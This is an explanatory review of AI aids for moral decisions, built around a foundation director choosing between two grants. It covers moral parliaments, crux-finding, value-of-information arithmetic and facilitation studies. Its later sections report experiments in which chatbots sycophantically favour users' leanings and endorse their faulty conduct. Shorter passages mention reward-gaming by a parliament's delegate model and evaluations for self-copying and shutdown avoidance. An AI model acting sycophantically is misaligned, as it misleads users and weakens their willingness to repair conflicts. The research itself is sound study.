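Adding utilitarians and "social engineers", who want to transform health systems to benefit future societies, moved more money to vaccines. But Clatterbuck says such changes may be less dramatic than expected.

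To bring out the moral differences in these demonstrations, Clatterbuck assumed that all the projects had effects of roughly the same size, which is not true of real projects. In the original tool, making one catastrophe project ten times larger made it a favourite under expected choiceworthiness but not under approval voting, in which delegates back every option they find acceptable. The software also needs a way to compare units between theories. Under each of its worldviews, each kind of beneficiary has an importance from 0 to 1, so if the director had given people a 1 under both of her theories, she would have set *k* to 1, perhaps without noticing.

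Being able to change the rule while keeping the delegates fixed may be the tool's most useful feature for someone like her. If the same project wins under every rule, she can stop worrying about which rule is right. If the result changes, as it does with her own grant, she needs a reason for her choice of rule too.

### Parliaments of AI delegates

The delegates in Rethink Priorities' tool are sets of numbers, whereas *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes using language models that argue in words. Each of these delegates represents one moral theory and has three parts. A generator writes an answer that fits the theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores the results.

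Their example is how twenty people stranded on a desert island should share a limited supply of food. The delegate for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, proposes giving food to those in need. The delegate for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights, changes this to food for everyone with priority for those in need. The utilitarian delegate adds that any food left over should reward productive work. The other two opening answers go round the group in the same way, which produces three final answers. Every evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the winner is the one with the highest total

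S(*A*) = Σ *w* × *s*(*A*)

where the sum runs over the theories, *w* is the credence in a theory and *s*(*A*) is its evaluator's score for the answer.

During training, a modifier would earn rewards for answers that suit its own theory and for answers that suit the whole group. It would get a bonus for a winning answer only if that answer also fitted its own theory well enough. Without this condition, it could earn rewards by ignoring its theory and producing answers that suit the rest of the group.

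Despite the name, the final step is a form of expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord show that expected choiceworthiness works like a vote in which delegates score every option and may not bargain, and the formula above works the same way. It therefore has the same comparison problem: if each evaluator scores its favourite answer 1 and its least favourite 0, a theory with little at stake gets as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. The rewriting is new, and can produce a compromise that nobody had listed.

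Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not whether the rewritten answers are good compromises or just longer ones. On morally contentious scenarios, their evaluators had a 57.3 per cent lower error than a model asked for a single score. But only the evaluators' prompts included examples, which may explain much of the improvement. The director could try the idea with an ordinary chatbot by asking it to argue for each theory in turn and then draft a grant that both sides could accept. She would still have to check that it hadn't understated one side's case.

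### Tests of language models as moral advisers

Philosophers have proposed several roles for an artificial moral assistant. In the most ambitious, the system works out the right action and the user follows it. In another, the user supplies her moral principles and the system tells her how to apply them. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) object that the first role leaves the user's moral judgement unused and the second may only repeat the views she already has. They favour a Socratic assistant, which lays out moral considerations and its reasoning so that she can decide for herself.

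They have the assistant list the possible actions and their likely consequences, then turn general values into rules for the situation, and finally check the consequences against those rules. The director's two theories would produce different rules in the second step. "Be fair" could become "spend the money as your donors expected" or "don't ignore suffering because of its species". When Galatolo and colleagues tested openly available models on a benchmark based on this framework, results varied widely. The models were particularly weak at abductive moral reasoning, which looks for the most plausible interpretation instead of deducing a conclusion from fixed premises.

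Most tests of moral competence don't check whether a model can notice what matters before judging a case. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Nearly all used cases whose morally important features someone had already picked out, and all but one judged the models' verdicts. Only 13 tested whether users could steer a model towards a different ethical framework, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. An assistant for the director would need both abilities.

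Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured the difference this preparation makes. In their first experiment, 590 people compared the answers that six language models and members of the public gave to 12 published moral cases. None of the models did significantly worse than the public at any of five tasks, which included weighing the relevant features and identifying missing information. GPT-4o did better on four of them. The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the researchers had selected the best human response to each case.

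The second experiment used 12 new cases in which the morally important features were buried among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at spotting those features. The models are old, and newer ones may have improved, but the reversal suggests that high scores on tidy cases are weak evidence of how a model will handle a messy one. If the director pastes in forty pages of board papers, an assistant may reason well about the two grants but miss a sentence on page 31 recording a promise to donors.

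Models also differ from people on questions where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It compares the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The two shares were close when commenters agreed. In the most divisive cases, they differed by about 0.34 for GPT models and about 0.3 for a group of different models answering together. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means a model gives the same verdict 84 times out of 100.

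A model that matched the split perfectly wouldn't be a good adviser either, because it would tell half its users that they were right and half that they were wrong, more or less at random. Telling them that people disagree, and why, would be more helpful. Worryingly for this purpose, Russo and colleagues also found that the ten values models mentioned most, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of all the values in the models' explanations, while people's top ten made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Prompting the models with values that people tend to raise on a given topic brought their verdicts closer to people's and somewhat widened the range of values they mentioned. An assistant could use the same technique to suggest considerations that the director had overlooked.

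People also have to be willing to listen to good advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants, in which people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. They especially distrusted advisers, human or artificial, who gave utilitarian advice, such as sacrificing one person to save several. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when participants agreed with an artificial adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

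An assistant that shows the director 100 against 90 could easily provoke this reaction, because adding up numbers looks utilitarian. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have to be utilitarian, since it can include a theory on which breaking a promise to donors is seriously wrong however much good the money does. She may find the result easier to trust if she can see that theory in the table. Myers and Everett measured whether people trust such advisers, which doesn't settle whether people should.

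## Finding the cruxes of a decision or a disagreement

The health programme beats the hen campaign on expected choiceworthiness by only 100 units to 90. A small change in one of the director's numbers could reverse that ranking. She can't investigate everything, so an assistant should help her find the numbers that could change where the grant goes and work out how much effort each one deserves.

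### Break-even analysis

An input's break-even point is the value at which two options tie when every other input stays fixed. The campaign is worth the moral credence × the chance of success × 500 units, and it ties with the health programme when that product is 100 units.

- Chance of success, with the credence held at 0.6: 0.6 × *p* × 500 = 100, so *p* = 100 / 300 = 1/3.
- Moral credence, with the chance of success held at 0.3: *q* × 0.3 × 500 = 100, so *q* = 100 / 150 = 2/3.

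Above either point, the campaign is the better choice. Each number would have to rise by one ninth to reach its break-even point, so she can't tell from the break-even points alone which number to worry about. She also has to consider how far each could plausibly move. If she thinks the chance of success could as easily be 0.2 as 0.4, it is a crux, because the break-even point falls within that range. If her moral credence could be anything from 0.5 to 0.65, it isn't a crux, because the whole range is below 2/3.

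Break-even points can also end an argument early. Two board members who accept the 0.6 but put the chance of success at 0.1 and 0.25 don't need to settle who is right, since both should vote for the health programme.

Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that would change the decision, though. With a chance of success of 0.32 and a credence of 0.63, neither number reaches its break-even point, yet the campaign is worth 0.63 × 0.32 × 500 = 100.8 units and is the better option. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* calls such combinations conjunctive cruxes. For example, a person might become vegetarian only if they were sure both that it was healthy and that it would reduce animal suffering. Conjunctive cruxes are common, but people are sometimes too quick to claim that they would have to be wrong about many things before they changed their minds. An assistant can check such a claim by changing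 the inputs in pairs and then in threes, which is roughly what Phillips's board did with its decision tree.

### The value of information

The value of information is the rise in a decision's expected value if the person gets an answer before choosing:

VOI = Σ p(*s*) × max EC(*a* | *s*) − max EC(*a*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *s*, p(*s*) is the probability of each answer, and "max" means the value of the best option *a*. Without an answer, the director's best option is the health programme, at 100 units.

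- Learning whether the campaign will succeed: with probability 0.3 the answer is yes, and the campaign is worth 0.6 × 500 = 300. With probability 0.7 the answer is no, and she funds the health programme for 100. The average is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 160, so the answer is worth 60 units.
- Learning which moral view is right: with probability 0.6 animals count, and the campaign is worth 0.3 × 500 = 150. With probability 0.4 only people count, and she funds the health programme for 100. The average is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 = 130, so the answer is worth 30 units.
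- Learning both: the campaign is the better grant only if it will succeed and animals count, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The average is 0.18 × 500 + 0.82 × 100 = 172, so the two answers together are worth 72 units.

Together the two answers are worth less than 60 + 30 = 90 units because one can make the other useless. If the director learns that the campaign will fail, she no longer needs to know whether hens matter, so the moral answer helps only in the 30% of cases where the campaign succeeds. In those cases it raises the expected value from 300 to 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340. It therefore adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 units to the forecast's 60, for a total of 72.

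If an assistant could resolve only one of the two questions, it should therefore choose the campaign's prospects. Learning that the campaign would succeed would raise its value from 90 units to 300, while learning that hens have moral standing would raise it only to 150. A system that picked the question with the least predictable answer would choose the moral one, because a 0.6 credence has 0.97 bits of uncertainty and a 0.3 chance has 0.88.

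The figures of 60 and 30 are upper limits because they assume a certain answer. The director might learn only whether the chance of success is nearer 0.2 or 0.4 from a real forecast. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, the campaign's expected value will be either 60 or 120 units. She would then get 100 or 120, an average of 110, so the forecast is worth 10 units. A team of human superforecasters would charge about a tenth of her grant. If both projects achieve results in proportion to their funding, paying that out of the grant leaves her with 0.9 × 110 = 99 units, slightly less than the 100 she would get without the forecast. A forecast that could move her estimate only to 0.28 or 0.32 would be worth nothing, because she would fund the health programme either way.

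She can't get a certain answer about hens, but she could spend a weekend reading about the question without using any of the grant. If the reading would leave her credence at 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, it is also worth 10 units. She might sensibly do it first, even though a perfect answer to the other question would be worth twice as much. An assistant should compare what she could realistically find out, and how much money and time it would take, instead of comparing only the values of perfect answers.

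### Asking a model to name the cruxes

Most people won't have put numbers on their decision, and the obvious shortcut is to ask a language model what the decision depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on forecasts. It defined a crux as a question on which a model's own forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, a model read scouting reports on both teams and listed the cruxes it expected. The model also made nine separate forecasts of each game from the same reports, and the researchers had it compare every pair to find where they disagreed.

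The two lists had little in common. Before one game, the model predicted that free-throw performance would be a crux, but one point on which its forecasts actually varied was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. To measure the overlap, Reber and colleagues pooled the lists, grouped cruxes that the same evidence would settle and counted the groups containing items from both. They then shuffled the labels, so that each crux belonged to a random list, and counted again. The real overlap was smaller than the shuffled one. Because the shuffle shows how much two lists from the same source would overlap, this result means that the model's predictions differed systematically from the real disagreements among its forecasts, but not that it would have done better by guessing.

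Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many. Comparing forecasts found more, and in the basketball games the number of distinct cruxes was still growing after nine forecasts. But comparison can't find an assumption that every forecast shares, however shaky it is. The cruxes it does find are also those in the model's reasoning, and the person the model advises may have others.

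Another benchmark, CruxBench, scores a model's cruxes by how far a prediction market moves when a question the model named is resolved. Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model scores 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking the moment of resolution at random.

The director can use the shortcut to collect candidate cruxes and then test them herself. She could put the same question to an assistant in several new conversations and list the points where the answers differ. If, according to one answer, the grant decision depends on the health programme's overheads, she can work out how high they would have to be to reduce the programme's value by more than a tenth, the loss needed for the campaign to win. If no plausible overheads would do that, the assistant was wrong to call them a crux.

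### Double crux

Suppose the chair of the director's board wants to fund the hens. He shares her 0.6 credence that animals count but gives the campaign a 0.5 chance of success, so for him it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 500 = 150 units. They disagree about whether the chance of success is above 1/3. If the chair came to doubt that, he would switch to the health programme, and if the director came to believe it, she would switch to the campaign. They could debate the ethics of farming all evening without either changing sides.

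CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, calls a belief like this a double crux. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, presents the search for one as a way for people who disagree to understand each other. It has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence about the same claim.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing a specific case or action.
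3. Look for the beliefs that would change each person's mind, first separately and then together, until one turns up on which they disagree and which matters to both.
4. Imagine the answer going each way, and check that it really would change both people's minds.
5. Repeat, with the crux as the new disagreement, until there is something to look up or test.

CFAR's example is an argument about school uniforms. One person supports them because he believes they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other calls this wishful thinking. If each would switch sides if they learned the other was right about this, they can stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence on how pupils treat each other. CFAR regards finding this double crux as progress in itself, because the two people now agree on which evidence matters.

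People using the method have to accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, be curious, and believe that a well-defined question has an answer even if nobody can find it. The last condition is easy to meet when the question is a campaign's chance of success, but harder when it is the moral status of hens. On that question, the director and the chair might identify their double crux perfectly and still have no experiment that could settle it.

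CFAR supported the double crux method with its own experience and asked readers to send in anecdotes, which is weak evidence. In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argues that any benefit comes from the humility and collaborative attitude the method requires, and that people who already have these gain nothing from looking for a double crux. Someone could test this by giving two groups the same instructions about attitude and teaching only one to look for double cruxes.

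### Disagreements with no single crux

Lewis also objects that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ, because most opinions rest on many considerations. One person's crux may not be the other's, and people may agree that a consideration matters but disagree about how much.

In the grant example, suppose the chair gives the campaign a 0.4 chance of success and has 0.8 credence that animals count, so the campaign is worth 160 units to him. The assistant can calculate what would happen if each of them adopted the other's numbers, with the health programme still worth 100 units.

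| Change | Campaign's value for the director | Campaign's value for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 160 |
| Adopts the other's chance of success | 120 | 120 |
| Adopts the other's moral credence | 120 | 120 |
| Adopts both | 160 | 90 |

Each number is a crux for the director, since changing either would persuade her to support the campaign, but the chair would change his vote only if he conceded both, so neither is a crux for him. A search for a double crux would fail, and the chair might seem stubborn when he is only further from his break-even point.

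Two people in this position can each give their strongest considerations, rank them by how much they would change the result, and discuss them in that order. CFAR also allows for such cases. If one person has clear cruxes and the other doesn't, they can work on the first person's, and someone with eight considerations, any five of which would be enough, can say so. In reply to Lewis's criticism, an instructor who taught double crux said that single cruxes are more common than one might expect, especially when people with similar goals disagree about what to do next. Many decisions fit that description better than disputes about God or tax do.

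The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a careful search for shared cruxes. In 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median probability they gave to such a catastrophe fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent among the worried participants and rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

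The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The questions that most informed each side were mostly different. The sceptics wanted to see harmful behaviour demonstrated, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems safe. These differences reflected broader ones, such as how much to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

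The institute points out that a single question is unlikely to settle a disagreement this large, because if one could, the people involved would already disagree less. A large disagreement about probabilities may also matter less than it appears to. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, so the probability they had spent eight weeks arguing about was not a crux for that person's choice of policy.

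Scientists who run joint studies with their opponents report similarly mixed results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which would not show up in a count of changed minds.

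### Crux Finder

An assistant could take over much of this search. *Hackathon categories*, a list of project ideas for a hackathon on using AI to improve reasoning, proposes a Crux Finder for people who keep talking past each other. One version works as follows:

1. The assistant interviews each person separately about their views.
2. It writes a synthesis that shows where the views differ.
3. It suggests hypotheses about what drives the differences.
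4. It checks whether each hypothesis is a plausible explanation.
5. It writes up both views together with the most plausible hypotheses.
6. It goes back to each person to ask how far they agree and what else the write-up brings to mind.
7. It repeats the process from the second step.

Separate interviews follow CFAR's advice to look for one's own cruxes before hearing anyone else's. The chair might also tell an assistant that he is embarrassed that he promised the campaign money, which he wouldn't say in front of the director.

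The fourth step is the most likely to go wrong. An assistant might wrongly attribute the gap between 90 and 160 to the chair being more comfortable with risk than the director, and both of them might find this convincing. But the different chances of success and moral credences in the table account for the whole gap. Without numbers like these, the assistant would have to rely on the two people to reject a bad hypothesis, and people may accept a fluent and flattering account of why they disagree.

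The proposal reports no results. It suggests checking whether the synthesis stops changing after the second or third round, but that can also happen because everyone is tired of correcting it. A better test would be to write down the supposed crux, give both people good evidence on it and see whether they change their minds. The proposal also suggests practising on AI systems that role-play a disagreement, which would be cheaper, though they may not behave much like real people.

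### Finding unstated assumptions

Sometimes the assistant has only a written argument to work with. The same list of ideas includes an Argument Parser, which would separate a text into assumptions, evidence, inferences, values and conclusions, and map how they connect. The search for unstated assumptions is the most useful part for finding cruxes.

Suppose the chair circulates a note: "Supermarkets in two neighbouring countries have given up caged eggs, so we should fund the hen campaign." An assistant can ask what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow:

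- Supermarkets here respond to pressure much as those abroad did.
- The campaign needs this grant to succeed.
- Hens matter enough for success to be worth more than the health programme.

The note gives no evidence for any of these assumptions, and the grant decision could depend on any of them. The parser may have listed some that the chair doesn't hold, because different sets of missing assumptions can complete the same argument. The chair may have left the second one unstated because he knows that another donor has withdrawn. *Hackathon categories* asks for a parser that indicates when a text leaves its assumptions unclear. The director should treat the list as questions for the chair.

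People can seem to agree while making different assumptions. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who agrees to "learn Torch" before debugging some software. He spends a week on PyTorch, a modern programming tool, but his manager meant an older one called Lua-Torch. Nothing in the transcript looks like a disagreement, and asking the two of them whether they disagree wouldn't help, because neither knows that they do.

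Liu and colleagues had language models read a conversation and write multiple-choice questions about it, which each participant then answered alone. Different answers revealed a possible disagreement, so no model had to judge whether one existed. The researchers tested this on invented conversations with planted disagreements, using another model to play the participants. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements it found. The best model scored 32.2 per cent when asked only to list hidden disagreements and 49.5 per cent when it wrote questions.

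They also trained a smaller model for the task and tried it on 18 real meetings. It brought out an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. These may not all be cruxes, since people can misunderstand each other about something that doesn't affect the decision. But one question could help the director's board: "Would you count success as a public promise from the supermarkets or the actual removal of cages?" If the chair's 0.4 is the chance of a promise and the director's 0.3 is the chance of removal, they may not disagree about the campaign's prospects.

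### Groups whose members know different things

A board may also disagree because its members have different information. Perhaps only one member knows of an offer to match any grant to the health programme. If doubling the money doubles the results, the match makes the programme worth 200 units, more than either the director or the chair thinks the campaign is worth. The board could debate hens at length without hearing about the offer, because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

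In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can help with this. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members could see four of them, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what its members knew.

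A third of the groups had no help. In another third, a facilitator based on GPT-5 sent private messages to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. The facilitator could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute or argue against an early favourite. Whenever someone posted a message, the system scored each of these moves from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and sent the best one only if it scored above 70. The facilitator couldn't see the ratings and didn't know the right answer.

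| Result | No help | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups unanimous for the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Private ratings of the best candidate shared, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages expressing agreement, compared with no help | – | 57% more | 59% more |

The success rate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent with either kind of help, but the discussions changed in different ways. Messages to the group led people to share more private information about the best candidate and to spend more time organising the decision. Private messages had no clear effect on sharing, but groups that got them repeated commonly known information about half as often as groups without help. The differences in sharing and repetition between the two kinds of help could be due to chance. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some who got private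 messages disliked not knowing what the others had been told.

This is good evidence that a facilitator can improve a group's decision without supplying the answer, but weaker evidence about why. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may have come from winning over the third member when two had already chosen correctly. That helped in this task because members earned a bonus for agreeing on the right person, but on the director's board the same push towards agreement could silence someone with a good reason to object. Even the groups that shared the most information mentioned fewer than half of the private ratings of the best candidate.

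Córdova and colleagues don't know whether the facilitator would help when a decision has no correct answer, or when people know each other well. They also didn't compare it with a trained human facilitator. The trial supports the part of Crux Finder that draws out what people know, but it didn't test the part that explains why they disagree, because the facilitator never looked for cruxes.

### Common ground and practice opponents

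The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, drafts a statement of a group's collective view and refines it over several rounds while trying to preserve the minority's criticisms. A statement that everyone can sign is useful for a citizens' assembly but may leave out the crux. For example, the director and the chair would both sign "The foundation should reduce as much suffering as it can" but would still vote for different grants.

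Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that common ground is sometimes the wrong goal. On subjects such as abortion or war, people may start from coherent but incompatible values, and their positions are often part of their identity. The researchers designed their prototype, CONSIDER, to help one person understand the disagreement better, whether or not that person changes their mind. They take this aim from John Stuart Mill, who thought that arguing with an opponent helps even someone who is right, because it keeps their belief from hardening into dogma.

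The user first picks a topic and narrows it to a specific issue. The system then asks what they believe, why and how strongly, and has them confirm a summary. Next, a separate AI agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's core values and the commitments they won't give up. Another agent argues from this profile and tries to work out whether the dispute is about facts or about which values come first. Finally, the system shows where the two sides agreed, where they differed and where they might agree on something they hadn't discussed. Writing the profile before the argument is meant to stop the opponent from drifting towards the user's views or simply reversing them.

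Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, or become more convinced of their original view because the challenge felt like an attack. The range of opponents could also be narrow if the underlying model has political or moral biases. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool clarifies anyone's values. The tool is also limited as preparation for a real meeting. The director could find the crux of an argument with an invented supporter of animal rights, then discover that the chair cares about hens for other reasons.

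### Rationalised and insincere cruxes

People sometimes give a crux that isn't their real reason. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that critics often raise an objection that is not their "true rejection", meaning they would still reject the view even if someone fully answered the objection. They needn't be lying. The chair may sincerely believe he favours the campaign because of its prospects, when he made up his mind years ago after visiting a battery farm.

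An assistant can test a stated crux by asking for a commitment before the evidence arrives. With 0.8 credence that animals count, the chair's break-even chance of success is 100 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.25. If he agrees in writing that a forecast below 0.25 would change his vote, and then still backs the campaign when the forecast is 0.15, the forecast wasn't his crux, or was only part of it. He may have a good reason he hadn't recognised, such as a belief that the foundation owes something to animals whatever the odds. The assistant should ask him about that before anyone accuses him of unfairly changing his criteria.

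Bad faith is harder to deal with. *Hackathon categories* warns that people in public disputes may make a claim because they would benefit if others believed it. Such a person can answer "What would change your mind?" by naming evidence that nobody could collect. Separate interviews may make bad faith easier, because the chair could give the assistant false reasons and the director would hear them in the assistant's neutral voice. In CFAR's version, both people have to explain their reasoning to each other, so each can at least question the other's.

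Nobody seems to have tested a crux-finding assistant on people who are trying to manipulate it. Until somebody does, the director should make sure that she and the chair can both see who made each claim, and that they ask each other the important questions directly. If he has promised the campaign money, no forecast will settle the argument, and she needs to know that before she pays for one.

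## How talking to an assistant changes what people choose

Suppose the director already leans towards the health programme when she describes her two grants to an assistant. If the assistant is sycophantic, it may give her more reasons to fund the programme, and she will make the same choice with more conviction. But it may also mention something she had overlooked and change her mind. Recent experiments have measured what people choose after such conversations, and the results depend a good deal on the topic and on the instructions the AI was given.

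### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from earlier economics research, so they couldn't pick the decisions most likely to produce a striking result. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on what the participant wanted, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions involved real money.

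Each decision had four steps:

1. The participant read a description and answered two questions to check that she had understood it.
2. She said which way she was leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot.
3. She went straight to her final choice, or first talked to either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. A random draw settled which.
4. She made her choice and said how sure she was that it was the best one for her.

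The conversations lasted about three minutes. Each opened with a ready-made message that included the participant's leaning, and the participant could edit the message. The baseline chatbot had instructions modelled on products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that could count for or against the choices and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. On average, the chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the choice the participant was leaning towards than against it.

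People who started out leaning in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to the baseline chatbot than without a chat, whereas an echo chamber should have moved them further apart. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and 0.81 apart after one, a drop of about a fifth. The standard deviation here measures how widely people's choices on a task vary.

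Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart.

The most likely explanation is that even a one-sided list of arguments contains some that the person hadn't thought of, and those are more likely to oppose the person's initial view. One participant, deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund shared with two strangers, leaned towards contributing little. The baseline chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting but pointed out that everyone would end up with less if they all did so. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot encouraged them to trust their instincts. Two cases prove very little, but the first shows how an agreeable reply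 can include a reason to reconsider.

The baseline chatbot also reduced people's errors on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. This counts against the idea that the chatbot brought the two groups' averages together merely by confusing people and making their choices more random.

When a task has no correct answer, a smaller gap is harder to interpret. Two people who can tolerate different amounts of risk should divide their $1,000 differently, and a chatbot that moved both towards the middle would help neither of them. In several of the published transcripts, the baseline chatbot suggested a moderate amount. So it didn't make people's choices more extreme, but nobody can tell whether they chose better on these tasks.

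The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. In ten of those, the change passed a lenient test of statistical significance, which about three tasks in 30 would pass by chance. The gap clearly widened in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. There was no sign that moral decisions differed from the rest.

### What extra sycophancy did

The more sycophantic chatbot tests whether one-sided advice affects people at all. In the table, "higher" and "lower" refer to the answer a participant was leaning towards, such as sending more or less money. Changes are measured in standard deviations, relative to having no chat.

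| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices by people leaning higher | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices by people leaning lower | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Sycophancy affects people's choices. The extra instruction cancelled nearly all of the conversation's effect, and what remained could be chance. The useful information in the conversation outweighed the sycophancy at the baseline level, but only roughly balanced it at the higher level.

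The share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect better than its agreement or flattery did. Some compliments are probably not a problem for the director, but she should worry if the assistant has left out the case for the hens.

To check whether other chatbots were worse, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 more models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, on average about as much as the baseline chatbot did, and there was no clear increase among models released since 2024. Users don't seem to want more sycophancy, since participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

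The choice of tasks limits how far these results apply. Most people have no strong feelings about a shared fund with two strangers, and the participants had only just read the rules, so a chatbot had plenty to tell them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where someone's identity or self-image is involved. They mention a study of four divisive political issues in which standard models did not change people's attitudes but openly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

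### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged that the writer was. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

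Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of this kind of support. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a single reply that either supported that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported them or disapproved.

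Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt they were "in the right" and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares people who got support with people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
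| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after supportive advice.

Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect, since someone who thinks about how a friend feels has more reason to apologise.

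People trusted the supportive AI more, rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues worry that this gives developers a reason to keep their products sycophantic. These results are compatible with people's slight dislike of extra sycophancy in the economic tasks, since people can prefer support to criticism and still see little use in a chatbot that agrees with everything.

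### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who talked to nobody, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive AI with a disapproving one. In the live chats, willingness to repair was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale with the supportive version than with the disapproving one. The supportive version may have made people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own, the disapproving version may have made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that readers often took neutral replies as support.

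In both studies, people stayed closer to their own side when the AI was more sycophantic, whether the subject was a shared fund or a quarrel. This is the only comparison the two studies share.

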